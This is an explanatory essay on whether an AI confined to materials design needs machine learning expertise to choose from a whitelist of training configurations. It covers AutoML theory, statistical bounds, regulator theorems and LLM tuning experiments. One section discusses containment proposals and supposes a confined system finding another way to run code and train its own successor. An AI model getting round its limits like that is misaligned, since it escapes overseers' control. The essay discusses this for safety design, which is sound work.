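# Does Choosing from Approved Machine Learning Options Still Require Machine Learning Expertise?

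## What the selector chooses, and why its knowledge matters

Machine learning means fitting a computer model to examples instead of writing the model's rules by hand. Specialists know which kinds of model suit which problems and why training goes wrong, and anyone who wants to build more capable AI needs much the same knowledge. One idea for making a powerful AI system safer is therefore to confine it to a single field and keep knowledge of how to build AI out of it. But many fields now use trained models routinely, and a confined system may well need one. A compromise would be to give the system a fixed list of approved options and let separate software do the training. This only helps if the system can choose well from the list without the expertise it is meant to lack.

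### A form with three fields

Suppose an AI system designs solid electrolytes, the materials that carry ions inside some batteries. It can propose thousands of compounds in an afternoon, but physically simulating just one takes hours. It therefore needs a property predictor, a model that immediately estimates a compound's conductivity from its composition and structure. To train one, the system can only fill in a form with three fields, choosing a configuration, a dataset and a search space, each from a list. It has no way to write training code.

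The selector is the system that fills in the form, though it could also be a person or a simpler program. It can choose only from the list, called the whitelist, so the whitelist's author doesn't have to foresee every bad option. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a work of fiction that sets out design principles for a limited AI, gives the general rule that boundaries should specify what is allowed rather than what is forbidden, and that the system should work out only what its task requires.

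Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, its parameters, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Hyperparameters are values that must be set before training starts and that training does not learn. *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) gives as examples the number of neurons in a hidden layer of a network and the number of data points that a leaf of a decision tree must contain before it can split. A configuration is one complete setting of a training run: the type of model and a value for each of its hyperparameters. A search space is the set of configurations that the training software may try. In the electrolyte case, the software starts from one configuration and may then try only others in the search space.

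A trial consists of training one configuration and scoring it. The score has to come from examples not used in training, because a model can fit its training examples very well and still do badly on new ones. This score is called the validation score. A common way to get a steadier score is k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into k equal parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, repeats this for each part and averages the results. Software that runs many trials and returns the best model is called an AutoML (automated machine learning) tool.

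### The choice as a formula

Researchers at first treated the choice as one of algorithm alone. *An Extensive Experimental Evaluation* tells the history: early work on *An Extensive Experimental Evaluation of Automated Machine Learning Methods for Recommending Classification* (2020)

In early work on automatic algorithm recommendation, researchers chose an algorithm for each dataset and assumed a default configuration, a fixed setting that tends to work on many tasks. Much of this work was meta-learning, which uses results from past tasks to choose for a new one. The field moved beyond this approach because an algorithm's success depends strongly on its hyperparameters. An entry that reads only "random forest" therefore leaves the selector to choose the hyperparameters.

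Thornton and colleagues named the task of making both choices together the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization problem, or CASH. In words: out of all the learning algorithms on the list, and all the settings that each one allows, find the pair with the lowest average error on held-back data. In symbols:

$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda}, \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

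Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of algorithms, $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the hyperparameter space of algorithm $A^{(j)}$, and $\lambda$ is one setting from that space. The data come in $k$ splits, each with a training part and a validation part. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error on the $i$-th validation part after training on the $i$-th training part, so lower is better. Thornton and colleagues worked on classification, and their loss was the share of examples that a model puts in the wrong class. For conductivity, the loss would be something like the average size of the error. "Argmin" means the choice that makes the expression smallest, and the stars mark that choice.

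Choosing an algorithm and choosing its hyperparameters become one choice if the algorithm's name is treated as another hyperparameter, at the root of a tree. The value chosen there determines which hyperparameters below it apply. Similarly, settings for a network's third layer apply only if the network has at least three layers. A configuration is then a single point in a structured space, and a program can search that space without information about what a layer is.

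Auto-WEKA, the tool that Thornton and colleagues built, does so with a loop. It keeps a record of the configurations it has tried and their losses, and fits a statistical model that predicts loss from settings. It uses the predictions to pick a promising configuration, runs the trial, adds the result to the record and starts again until the time runs out. "Promising" has an exact meaning here. If $c_{\min}$ is the lowest loss so far and $c(\lambda)$ is the loss of an untried configuration, the improvement is

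$$I_{c_{\min}}(\lambda) = \max\{c_{\min} - c(\lambda),\ 0\}$$

Since $c(\lambda)$ is unknown before the trial, the tool takes the expected value under its statistical model. A configuration can rank high because the model predicts a low loss, or because the prediction is so uncertain that a low loss remains possible. One version of the search also picks every second configuration at random, in case the model is misleading.

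This is a blind search, meaning it uses the coded options and their scores but no information about what the options mean. It still relies on some human knowledge, because people wrote down the ranges and the tree.

CASH covers only part of the form. In the formula, the data $\mathcal{D}$ and the spaces $\Lambda^{(j)}$ are given, but the electrolyte system must also choose a dataset and a search space. Extending the minimum over datasets would not work, because each dataset would bring its own validation examples, and the selector could lower its loss by choosing the dataset with the easiest ones. Leakage makes this worse. It is information in the training data that inflates the validation score but will be missing in real use. Suppose one dataset includes a density measured on a finished sample of each compound. A model that relies on that column may score well and then fail on compounds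 that nobody has made yet. No number of trials on that dataset will reveal the problem, but a materials scientist who knows how the density was obtained might see it at once. A good choice therefore depends partly on knowledge of the field, which the selector is allowed to have.

### Four grades of knowledge

Whether the selector needs to know machine learning depends on which of at least four meanings "know machine learning" has. The table uses one hyperparameter as an example, the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters.

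| Grade | What it covers | Example: the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue knowledge | The name of each option and the values it accepts | It is a number between 0.0001 and 0.1 |
| Matching knowledge | Which options tend to suit which data | On data like these, values near 0.001 usually do well |
| Diagnostic knowledge | Why training succeeds or fails | The loss shot up because the steps overshoot; smaller steps will cure that and more data will not |
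| Constructive knowledge | How to build new methods | How to devise a training rule that adapts its own step size |

Deep expertise here means diagnostic and constructive knowledge: understanding why training methods work or fail, well enough to build or change them without the tool. Catalogue and matching knowledge fall short of this. For example, a spreadsheet of past results holds a lot of matching knowledge but no explanation of why the methods worked or failed.

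Many disputes about the whitelist arise because people have different grades of knowledge in mind. Someone who says the selector must know machine learning may mean matching knowledge, while someone who disagrees may mean the ability to invent a training method, so both can be right. The boundary between matching and diagnostic knowledge is also not entirely sharp. "Large networks do badly on small datasets" is a matching rule, but a selector that can apply it to unfamiliar cases and knows when to expect exceptions already understands some of the reason behind it.

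### Four places where the expertise can sit

A good choice draws on knowledge from somewhere, and the selector is only one candidate.

Whoever writes the list can do a great deal in advance. Auto-WEKA's list contains 39 classification algorithms from WEKA, an open-source package. Of these, 27 work alone, and the other 12 wrap or combine them. The list also includes 3 methods for searching over the input features and 8 for judging them. People had to implement all of these before anyone could choose among them. *Auto-Model* (2019) counts this as a serious defect of the approach and calls the work "extremely difficult and laborious". For a safety designer, it is closer to an advantage, because the selector never needs to know how to implement the algorithms. At the extreme, the list could contain only one default configuration. The selector would then need no knowledge of machine learning for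 that field of the form, but would also get no benefit from choosing.

Expertise can also be built into the tool. Auto-WEKA automatically leaves out algorithms that cannot handle a given dataset, for instance because some values are missing, so the selector doesn't have to know which ones to exclude. Other tools store much more expertise. According to *Auto-CASH* (2020), the Auto-Model tool extracts experimental results from published machine learning papers to build a knowledge base for selecting algorithms. Auto-CASH itself relies on a model pre-trained by meta-learning. Such tools store mostly matching knowledge, and a selector that could read this knowledge would gain it too.

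A selector can also use computing time in place of knowledge, by running trials. If it doesn't know which of twenty configurations is best, it can train all twenty. The time required grows quickly with the number of choices. Six hyperparameters with five permitted values each give 15,625 configurations, and at ten minutes per trial a single machine would need about 108 days to try them all. Search loops like Auto-WEKA's aim to find a good configuration in a small fraction of that time, but they still have to run a trial to get each score.

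The selector has to supply whatever the author, the tool and the trial budget do not, and the dispute is really about how much that is. It may be close to nothing when the list is short, the tool is well stocked and trials are quick, or large when the list is long and each trial takes a week. Thornton and colleagues observed that many people pick algorithms by "reputation or intuitive appeal" and leave the hyperparameters at their defaults. They hoped their tool would reduce what non-experts had to supply and help them choose better. Studies of novices test whether such tools do this.

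### Why a designer would want an ignorant selector

A whitelist limits only what the selector can submit through the form. If the selector found another way to run code, deep machine learning expertise would let it train any model, including its own successor. Without that expertise it could do much less, so its ignorance serves as a second safeguard.

Most of the background to this idea comes from three proposals for limited AI systems. None of them involves removing machine learning knowledge from a system that still has to obtain trained models.

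*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) is the closest in method. Drexler assumes that AI systems can already improve AI systems, nobody can read what is inside them, commercial pressure guarantees their use, and no full solution to the safety problem is ready. He suggests having one AI system rewrite another to have the shortest possible description (MDL stands for "minimum description length") while keeping its ability to learn. This removes facts, which take up space and are easy to teach again, and leaves a powerful learner that knows very little. The designers then teach each copy of it one specialty and control what information it receives, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. Restarting a specialist from a saved state after each task keeps it from accumulating what the tasks reveal.

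On Drexler's account, a learner whose knowledge is restricted would more likely keep machine learning than lose it. The knowledge it must retain, perhaps only implicitly, presumably falls within what he calls the "formal sciences", which in his table include mathematics, statistics and computer science. The learner also has to pass tests of open-ended learning and recursive improvement. His reasoning about what metering can exclude supports the same conclusion. A system that never receives the vocabulary of Chinese will lack it, because no one can guess it from first principles. But much of the theory of why training works can be worked out that way, and a system good at statistics might derive some of it. Practical knowledge, such as which learning rate works on which data, looks easier to withhold, since somebody has to measure it. Drexler warns that it is sometimes very hard to judge how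 much a system can infer.

He comes close to describing the whitelist when he discusses how to measure the length of a description. He notes that a description could refer to "packaged, opaque algorithms selected from a given library", which would reduce many algorithms to index numbers. The electrolyte system has nearly this form, but he is counting information there and does not ask what it takes to pick the right number. His appendix sketches an engineering system made of specialists, in which some components generate designs, others evaluate them, and the evaluators can consult outside specialists in physical modelling. A property predictor would fit naturally as one of those outside specialists.

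*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) also lists knowledge metering among the ways to constrain AI systems. It separates AI products from the processes that develop them, which is more directly relevant to the selector. The deep expertise is in the development services, and a product such as a materials designer can do without it. But the report also argues that a system can keep safely to its task while having broad knowledge of the world. If that is right, the selector's ignorance may matter less than the limits on its task.

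*Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a powerful AI that people build from algorithms they understand and that does not extensively modify itself. The entry concerns AI design itself, but it restricts what the system does and not what it knows. Picking from a whitelist of familiar methods seems compatible with this. However, the entry cautions that intending to build such a system does not guarantee getting one. Humans cannot rewrite their own brains, but they wanted to do arithmetic differently, so they made calculators from the materials around them. A materials system whose list lacks a good enough predictor would have a similar reason to improvise one. Gwern Branwen's argument that tools tend to become agents raises a related worry.

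In the comments under the entry, one critic sees no meaningful difference between "self-modification" and AI systems doing AI design, which people already do with powerful software. The reply is that a network in training can count as "improving itself", but that training doesn't change the algorithm so much that people stop understanding it. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*, Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, similarly distinguishes the improvement that happens in normal training from self-improvement proper. By that standard, ordering a conductivity predictor from a list is on the harmless side. Another commenter asks about a harder case, an agent that keeps finding better features and training itself on them. A selector that orders a hundred predictors and bases its later choices on the earlier ones comes closer to that case.

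Evan Hubinger's "STEM AI" proposal, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), confines a model to problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and uses tools for inspecting its internals to check that it considers nothing else. The aim is to keep it from modelling humans, since a system without a detailed picture of people should be worse at deceiving them. The proposal involves machine learning as a subject only by implication. A model that thinks only about what is in its sandbox could still create other models that think about things outside it, and Hubinger regards the difficulty of passing safety guarantees on to those models as particularly bad for this proposal. A whitelist with a fixed training tool is one possible answer, because each new model would then come from a configuration that somebody had approved. Hubinger also notes that the technology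 a STEM AI produces could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any likelier to be aligned with human interests. The proposal's stated purpose doesn't exclude machine learning, which is a technical subject. A STEM AI could therefore learn a great deal about training models without learning anything about making them safe, because work on aligning AI with people requires thinking about people, which the proposal rules out.

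## What theory says about choosing without knowledge

A selector that knows nothing about machine learning can still compare the options' scores. Probability theory can be used to bound how bad the resulting choice will be, and to calculate how much the selector loses by its ignorance when it can't score every option.

### Picking the best score from a fixed list

Suppose the whitelist holds $K$ options, the tool trains all of them, and the electrolyte system picks the one with the lowest average loss on $n$ held-out examples. The risk is that an option happens to do better on those examples than it would on others from the same source, and a longer list gives more options the chance to get lucky in this way.

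To bound the effect of luck, scale the loss so that it lies between 0 and 1 on every example. (Classification error already does. For errors in conductivity, somebody would have to set a cap.) Let $L_i$ be the true average loss of option $i$, once trained, over everything the source could produce, and let $\hat{L}_i$ be its average over the held-out examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that one option's score is off by more than $\varepsilon$:

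$$\Pr\left(|\hat{L}_i - L_i| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The chance that at least one of the $K$ scores is off by that much is at most $K$ times as large. Setting $2Ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to a small number $d$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/d)}{2n}}$$

So with probability at least $1-d$, every score on the list is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Call the selector's pick $p$ and the truly best option $b$. Then

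$$L_p \le \hat{L}_p + \varepsilon \le \hat{L}_b + \varepsilon \le L_b + 2\varepsilon$$

The middle step holds because the selector took the lowest score. The pick is therefore within $2\varepsilon$ of the best option on the list. The table gives this margin at 95% confidence ($d = 0.05$).

| Options on the list | Margin with 10,000 held-out examples | Margin with 200 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
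| 10 | 0.035 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.059 | 0.42 |

Going from ten options to a million makes the margin only 1.7 times as wide, because the margin depends on the logarithm of $K$. The number of held-out examples matters far more. The guarantee would be almost useless to a materials scientist who can hold out only 200 measured compounds, although it describes a worst case and the actual shortfall will usually be smaller. The guarantee also doesn't apply directly to k-fold cross-validation, because the rounds share training data and so are not independent.

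The derivation does not depend on what the options are, so an expert who picked by score would get the same guarantee as a selector given only index numbers.

### Reusing the held-out examples

The argument assumed that somebody fixed the options before seeing any scores. Auto-WEKA's search loop instead uses earlier losses to decide what to try next. It may therefore try a configuration because of chance features of the held-out set, and the score on that same set will then overstate how well the configuration performs on new data.

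As an extreme case, suppose 1,000 models guess at random on 10,000 held-out examples with yes-or-no answers. Each model is right about half the time, but by luck some score 50.4% and others 49.6%. If someone then reverses the answers of every model that scored below half and takes a majority vote of all 1,000, the vote will get about 60% of the held-out examples right, but only 50% of new ones. That gap of 0.10 is larger than the 0.023 that the formula allows for 1,001 options fixed in advance.

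A strict whitelist gives some protection here. The guarantee covers all the options on the list at once, so it covers whichever ones the search visits, provided that $K$ counts the whole list and not just the trials. In the earlier example of 15,625 configurations, the pick is within 0.052 of the best configuration tried, however the search moved between them. The protection fails if the search space is continuous, and so has no finite count, or if the selector can respond to scores by changing something outside the count, such as the features. The usual remedy is to hold out another set of examples that the search never uses. With 95% confidence, the score of a single model tested once on 10,000 fresh examples is off by no more than 0.014.

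### Fifty-nine random draws

So far the tool has had to train every option on the list. If the selector instead draws configurations at random, each draw has a 95% chance of missing the best 5% of the space. The chance that $m$ independent draws all miss is $0.95^m$, and

$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.951$$

Fifty-nine random draws therefore have a 95% chance of including at least one configuration from the top 5%, regardless of the size of the space or the number of hyperparameters. At ten minutes a trial, 59 trials take just under ten hours, compared with 108 days for all 15,625 configurations. Since the draws don't depend on the scores, the bound for fixed lists still applies to choosing among the drawn configurations.

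But the top 5% is a rank, and the designer cares about the loss. Suppose ten of 1,000 configurations reach a loss of 0.05 and the other 990 have a loss of 0.30. The top 5% contains fifty configurations, and forty of them have a loss of 0.30. Fifty-nine draws have only a 45% chance of including one of the ten best. In a flatter space, where most configurations score about the same, a single draw might be enough. The designer has to take measurements to find out which kind of space a real task has.

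Whether good values fill 5% of the space also depends on how someone set up the space. Suppose the learning rate can be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the good values run from 0.0005 to 0.002. If the tool draws evenly across the range, only 1.5% of its draws are good. If it draws evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives each tenfold step equal weight, about 20% are. The average wait for a good value falls from 67 draws to five. Someone who has tuned learning rates before would choose the logarithmic scale without thinking about it, and a blind selector that uses this scale then benefits from that person's expertise.

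### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) shows that an algorithm's gains on one class of problems are offset by losses on another. The result assumes a finite list of options and a finite set of possible losses. Under these assumptions, any two search methods that never repeat a trial perform equally well after the same number of trials, when performance is averaged with equal weight over every way of assigning losses to options.

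An example with four options, each either good or bad, shows why. There are sixteen possible combinations of good and bad options. An expert who always starts with the random forest finds it good in eight of them, and a novice who starts with the last option alphabetically also succeeds in eight. After two trials, four combinations remain possible, and each untried option is good in two of them, so the earlier results don't help in choosing what to try next. In this setting, neither expertise nor clever search improves the chance of finding a good option.

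The theorem implies that beating random draws on average requires some fit between the search method and the problems. An ignorant selector may still do well, because the whitelist's author or the tool can supply that fit. Auto-WEKA's statistical model, for example, relies on similar settings tending to give similar losses, which its designers knew but the selector doesn't need to know. The theorem rules out only doing better than random on all problems at once, and it doesn't affect the result about 59 draws, which holds for every assignment separately.

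Real problems are also far from an even sample of all assignments. In almost every assignment, losses vary without pattern, so the loss at a learning rate of 0.001 doesn't help predict the loss at 0.0011. Training rarely behaves like that. *Conditions that Obviate the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* derives conditions that must hold for the theorems to apply to common combinatorial problems, where the task is to find the best arrangement of discrete parts, and it is often easy to check that a class of problems doesn't meet them. Some knowledge is still needed, but it may be no more than the assumption that neighbouring settings behave alike.

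### The price of knowledge in trials

Suppose that 0.1% of the options are good enough and that a trial reveals whether an option is one of them. Choosing at random then takes 1,000 trials on average to find a good one. A better-informed selector whose guesses are good 10% of the time needs ten on average, which is 100 times fewer. Each bit of information halves the average number of trials, so the selector has supplied about $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits.

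| Share of guesses that are good | Average trials | Bits supplied | Average cost at \$1 a trial | Average cost at \$100,000 a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (blind) | 1,000 | 0 | \$1,000 | \$100 million |
| 1% | 100 | 3.3 | \$100 | \$10 million |
| 10% | 10 | 6.6 | \$10 | \$1 million |
| 50% | 2 | 9.0 | \$2 | \$200,000 |

The 6.6 bits save 990 trials. If each trial costs a dollar, a designer worried about safety would presumably pay the extra \$990 to keep the selector ignorant. If each costs \$100,000, the saving is \$99 million, and the designer would find it hard to resist letting some expertise in.

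But the savings shrink quickly as knowledge improves. At the higher price, raising the share of good guesses from 0.1% to 1% saves \$90 million. Raising it to 10% saves another \$9 million, and raising it from there to 50% saves \$800,000. Crude knowledge therefore accounts for most of the savings, and it can be stated very briefly. Switching to a logarithmic scale for the learning rate was worth 3.7 bits in the example above. Two hints of that size, about hyperparameters that don't affect each other, would be worth more than the 6.6 bits, and the list's author could build both into the search space.

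This changes if the budget is fixed. With only three trials, a selector whose guesses are good 10% of the time succeeds in 27% of cases, and one whose guesses are good 50% of the time succeeds in 88%. The blind selector succeeds in 0.3%. The case for an expert selector is therefore strongest when the tool can run only a few trials and nobody can extend the budget.

The number of bits measures how much better the guesses are, but not what kind of knowledge improved them. A page of someone else's rules of thumb could supply 6.6 bits as well as deep expertise could.

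### Does a good selector have to contain a model?

A well-known theorem seems to show that a selector can't succeed without knowledge. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, studied regulators, meaning anything that acts on a system to keep an outcome under control, such as an airport control tower or a brain. If the title were true without qualification, a selector that reliably got good models out of the training tool would need to contain a model of machine learning.

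The theorem is narrower. The system is in some state $S$, the regulator takes an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. Conant and Ashby call the regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of $Z$, a measure of how varied the outcomes are. A regulator that sometimes produces outcome $z_1$ and sometimes $z_2$ in the same state isn't optimal, because shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes less varied. So in each state, all the actions an optimal regulator takes lead to the same outcome, and it could always take just one of them without doing worse. The simplest optimal regulator's action is therefore a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They grant that other regulators may do just as well without being models, but call those "unnecessarily complex".

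Neither Conant and Ashby nor the later writers who criticised or repaired their theorem apply it to choosing machine learning configurations, so its variables have to be matched to this case. The natural reading is that $S$ is the learning task, $R$ the chosen configuration and $Z$ the resulting loss. The theorem then implies that the simplest optimal selector always picks the same configuration for the same task. A lookup table can be such a selector, and so can one that picks the default configuration every time, if nothing on the list gives steadier results. A selector whose choices always fail in the same way also counts as optimal, because its outcomes never vary.

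Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, illustrates the same complaint with a golf putter. The green slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is therefore a perfect regulator, and its angle is trivially a function of where the hole is, but the putter models nothing. Thobani argues that a real internal model has to make predictions about the system that the agent can use to guide its actions.

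John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, reworked the theorem to get something closer to the title, which he suggests may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021), the regulator gets its information in two rounds. It sees some data $X$, keeps a summary $M$, and later sees further data $Y$, which determine what problem it has to solve. It then acts on $M$ and $Y$ alone. Wentworth shows that $M$ must match the regulator's best possible beliefs about the system, the probability distribution $P(S \mid X)$, if four conditions hold:

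- The regulator acts optimally.
- Information arrives in more than one round, and the regulator has to store what it will need.
- The regulator stores as little as it can without losing optimality.
- The later problems are varied enough that, for any two different sets of beliefs, at least one problem has a different best strategy under each.

The summary distinguishes two values of $X$ exactly when they lead to different beliefs. If the beliefs are the same, the regulator faces the same problems with the same best strategies, so distinguishing the values would waste storage. If the beliefs differ, some later problem calls for different strategies, so the summary has to distinguish the values.

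For the electrolyte system, $X$ would be what it had already learned about training models, and $Y$ would be the task at hand together with the form. The second condition fits well enough, but the others are doubtful. The system needs only a good enough predictor, so it doesn't have to find the optimum or store the minimum. It also orders much the same kind of model repeatedly, so its problems may not be varied at all. Trials weaken the case further. If the tool accurately scores every option after the task arrives, the best choice is the one with the lowest score, whatever the selector believed before, and the fourth condition fails. A selector needs prior knowledge only to the extent that it can't get that knowledge from trials.

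Even if all four conditions held, Wentworth's theorem would show only that the summary contains beliefs about which configurations do well on which tasks, which is matching knowledge. The theorem also doesn't specify how the regulator encodes those beliefs, so a huge table would satisfy it just as well as a compact theory of why training works.

More recent versions leave the same gap. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends Wentworth's simpler variants to outcomes that are partly random. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as information comes in. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, as they would be for a selector that always orders the default.

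*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) instead uses compression, comparing how many bits it takes to describe the system's output with the regulator on and off. The probability of a particular regulator and system pair roughly halves for each bit by which the information they share falls short of that difference. A regulator that greatly simplifies the output is therefore unlikely to be ignorant of the system, though it could be. The shared information need not be a working copy of the system, so a spreadsheet of past results could provide plenty of it.

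The most useful result for the whitelist comes from a different line of work. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue goals made of several steps in sequence. Their environment has finitely many states, the agent can see all of them, and the rules don't change. They prove that if an agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent at all goals of up to $m$ steps, one can recover from its behaviour the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The method is to offer the agent choices between two goals and note which one it pursues, since its choice indicates which it is likelier to achieve. With a failure rate of at most $\delta$ relative to the best agent, the recovered value $\hat{P}$ satisfies

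$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(m-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.04$, the error can be as large as 0.72 when goals have two steps, which is too large to be useful, but it is at most 0.10 when goals have fifty steps. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. This version recovered the environment's rules with low average error, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

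But they prove that nobody can recover these probabilities, even roughly, from the behaviour of an agent that cares only about the immediate result of one action, so such an agent need not have learned them. A selector that fills in the form once and accepts the result is close to this case. It still needs a ranking of the options, but the scores can provide one.

A selector that had to steer training itself, over dozens of steps and for many different goals, would come much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. It would have to lower the learning rate when the loss shot up, for example, or add data when the model did badly on new examples. It would have to encode diagnostic knowledge, because it would have to predict which change would fix a bad run. The form with three fields avoids this by leaving those steps to the tool. On this evidence, the number of decisions a selector has to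 make in sequence and the variety of goals it has to meet matter more than the length of the list.

### What the arguments take for granted

The bound for fixed lists concerns the validation score, so it is useful only if that score is reliable. With data leakage, the proof would still hold, but the chosen model would be useless. Hoeffding's inequality also requires the held-out examples to come from the same distribution as the cases the model will later be used on. A system that designs electrolytes deliberately breaks this condition because it looks for compounds unlike the known ones. A predictor that ranks first on familiar oxides may therefore not rank first on the compounds the system proposes.

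Trials also have to be affordable. The 59 random draws cost \$59 at a dollar each but \$5.9 million at \$100,000 each, and someone choosing without knowledge has no cheaper way to get the same assurance.

Finally, the list has to contain a good option. The bound compares the pick with the best option available, so if the best of 1,000 options has a true loss of 0.40, a pick at 0.44 satisfies it. The selector's scores would show the problem, since with 10,000 held-out examples they are accurate to within 0.023. The selector could report to its operators that nothing on the list works well, but it lacks the knowledge to work out what they should add.

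## Experiments with many trials: blind search against selectors that know machine learning

A direct way to test whether a selector needs machine learning expertise is to give a blind method and a knowledgeable selector the same search space and number of trials, then compare the resulting models. In 2025 and 2026 several groups did roughly this, with large language models (LLMs) as the knowledgeable selector. An LLM has learned from a lot of text about training models and can explain what a learning rate does, but it may still be bad at searching. So if blind search wins, the task didn't require expertise, though an expert who searched better than the LLM might still have found a better model. The comparison also assumes that each trial takes little time and compute and that the validation score is reliable.

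### How two blind methods work

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) looks for settings that are common among good trials and rare among bad ones. It begins with some random trials, ten by default in Optuna, a widely used tuning package. It then ranks all the trials so far by loss and splits them into a good group, which holds the best fraction $\gamma$, and the rest. For each group it estimates how densely the trials cover each part of the search space, by placing a small bump on every value tried and adding up the bumps. This gives a density $\ell(\lambda)$ for the good group and $g(\lambda)$ for the rest. TPE draws some candidates from $\ell$, runs the one with the highest ratio $\ell(\lambda)/g(\lambda)$, adds the result to the record and ranks the trials again. TPE never models the loss itself, as Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov (2025) point out in *Reproducibility Study of Large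 Language Model Bayesian Optimization*.

Bayes' rule shows why the ratio is the right thing to maximise. The chance that a configuration belongs in the good group is

$$\Pr(\text{good} \mid \lambda) = \frac{\gamma\,\ell(\lambda)}{\gamma\,\ell(\lambda) + (1-\gamma)\,g(\lambda)} = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,g(\lambda)/\ell(\lambda)}$$

and this rises with $\ell/g$. Suppose the good group is the best fifth of the trials. If learning rates near 0.001 are three times as dense in the good group as in the rest, a new trial there has a 43% chance of being good. If rates near 0.05 are eight times as dense among the rest, the chance there is 3%. "Tree-structured" refers to the tree of choices described earlier: TPE estimates the densities for a third layer's settings only from trials that had a third layer.

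CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, keeps a cloud of probability over the search space and moves it towards better results. The cloud is a Gaussian distribution, from which the method draws its configurations:

$$\lambda \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\ \sigma^2 C)$$

The mean $\mu$ is the centre of the cloud and is itself a configuration. The step size $\sigma$ sets how far the draws spread, and the covariance matrix $C$ sets the cloud's shape. After running a batch of draws, CMA-ES ranks them and moves $\mu$ to an average of the better ones, weighted toward the best. It stretches $C$ along the directions where the successful draws lay. It increases $\sigma$ if the mean has been moving the same way for several rounds and reduces $\sigma$ if the mean has been going back and forth.

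The matrix lets CMA-ES learn relationships between hyperparameters. For example, deep networks and large batches of training examples both use a lot of memory, so a machine may have room for either one but not both. Although no part of the program represents memory, $C$ acquires a negative entry for depth and batch size if deep networks do well with small batches and shallow ones with large batches. Later draws then tend to pair deeper networks with smaller batches.

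### Tuning a small language model

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods on one task from autoresearch. In that project, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an LLM repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model of about 50 million parameters. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

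To get a fixed search space, Ferreira and colleagues had a program collect every capitalised setting in Karpathy's training script. This gave 14 hyperparameters, including network depth, two batch sizes, four learning rates and the attention pattern (how much of the preceding text each layer uses). They set the ranges by hand. Each trial trained one configuration for five minutes on a single graphics processor. Each method had 24 hours of training time, excluding the time the LLMs took to answer, and ran three times with different random seeds. All methods started from Karpathy's own configuration, which scored about 0.991.

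The LLM in the main comparison was Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Its prompt described the network type, training data, hardware and permitted ranges, listed the past trials, and included a warning about running out of memory. In one arm, the LLM named the next configuration directly. Another arm used LLAMBO, a method in which an LLM proposes candidates and also predicts their scores. The blind methods were TPE, CMA-ES, random search and SMAC. Like Auto-WEKA's loop, SMAC fits a statistical model that predicts loss from settings. The table gives the best score each method found, as a mean and standard deviation over the three runs. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

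| Method | Best score (lower is better) | Trials per run | Out of memory | Completed trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 317 | 11% | 282 |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 431 | 36% | 276 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 336 | 16% | 282 |
| LLAMBO, original design | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 496 | 48% | 258 |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 568 | 56% | 250 |
| LLM naming configurations | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 289 | 1% | 286 |

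TPE improved on the expert's starting point by about 1.4%. The LLM that named configurations barely improved on it and did worse than random draws. The gap between TPE and the LLM is about seven times the standard deviation of TPE's runs, so it is worth taking seriously even with only three runs.

Memory failures account for part of the pattern. Much of the search space is unusable because training crashes when a configuration needs more memory than the processor has. Ferreira and colleagues recorded each crash as a score of 100, far worse than any real result. TPE puts such trials in its bad group and CMA-ES ranks them last, so both methods soon chose fewer configurations that crashed. LLAMBO crashed almost as often as random search, although its prompts included a warning and its record showed the earlier crashes. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that LLMs of this size struggle to keep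 track of a search, and that avoiding crashes mattered more than trying varied configurations.

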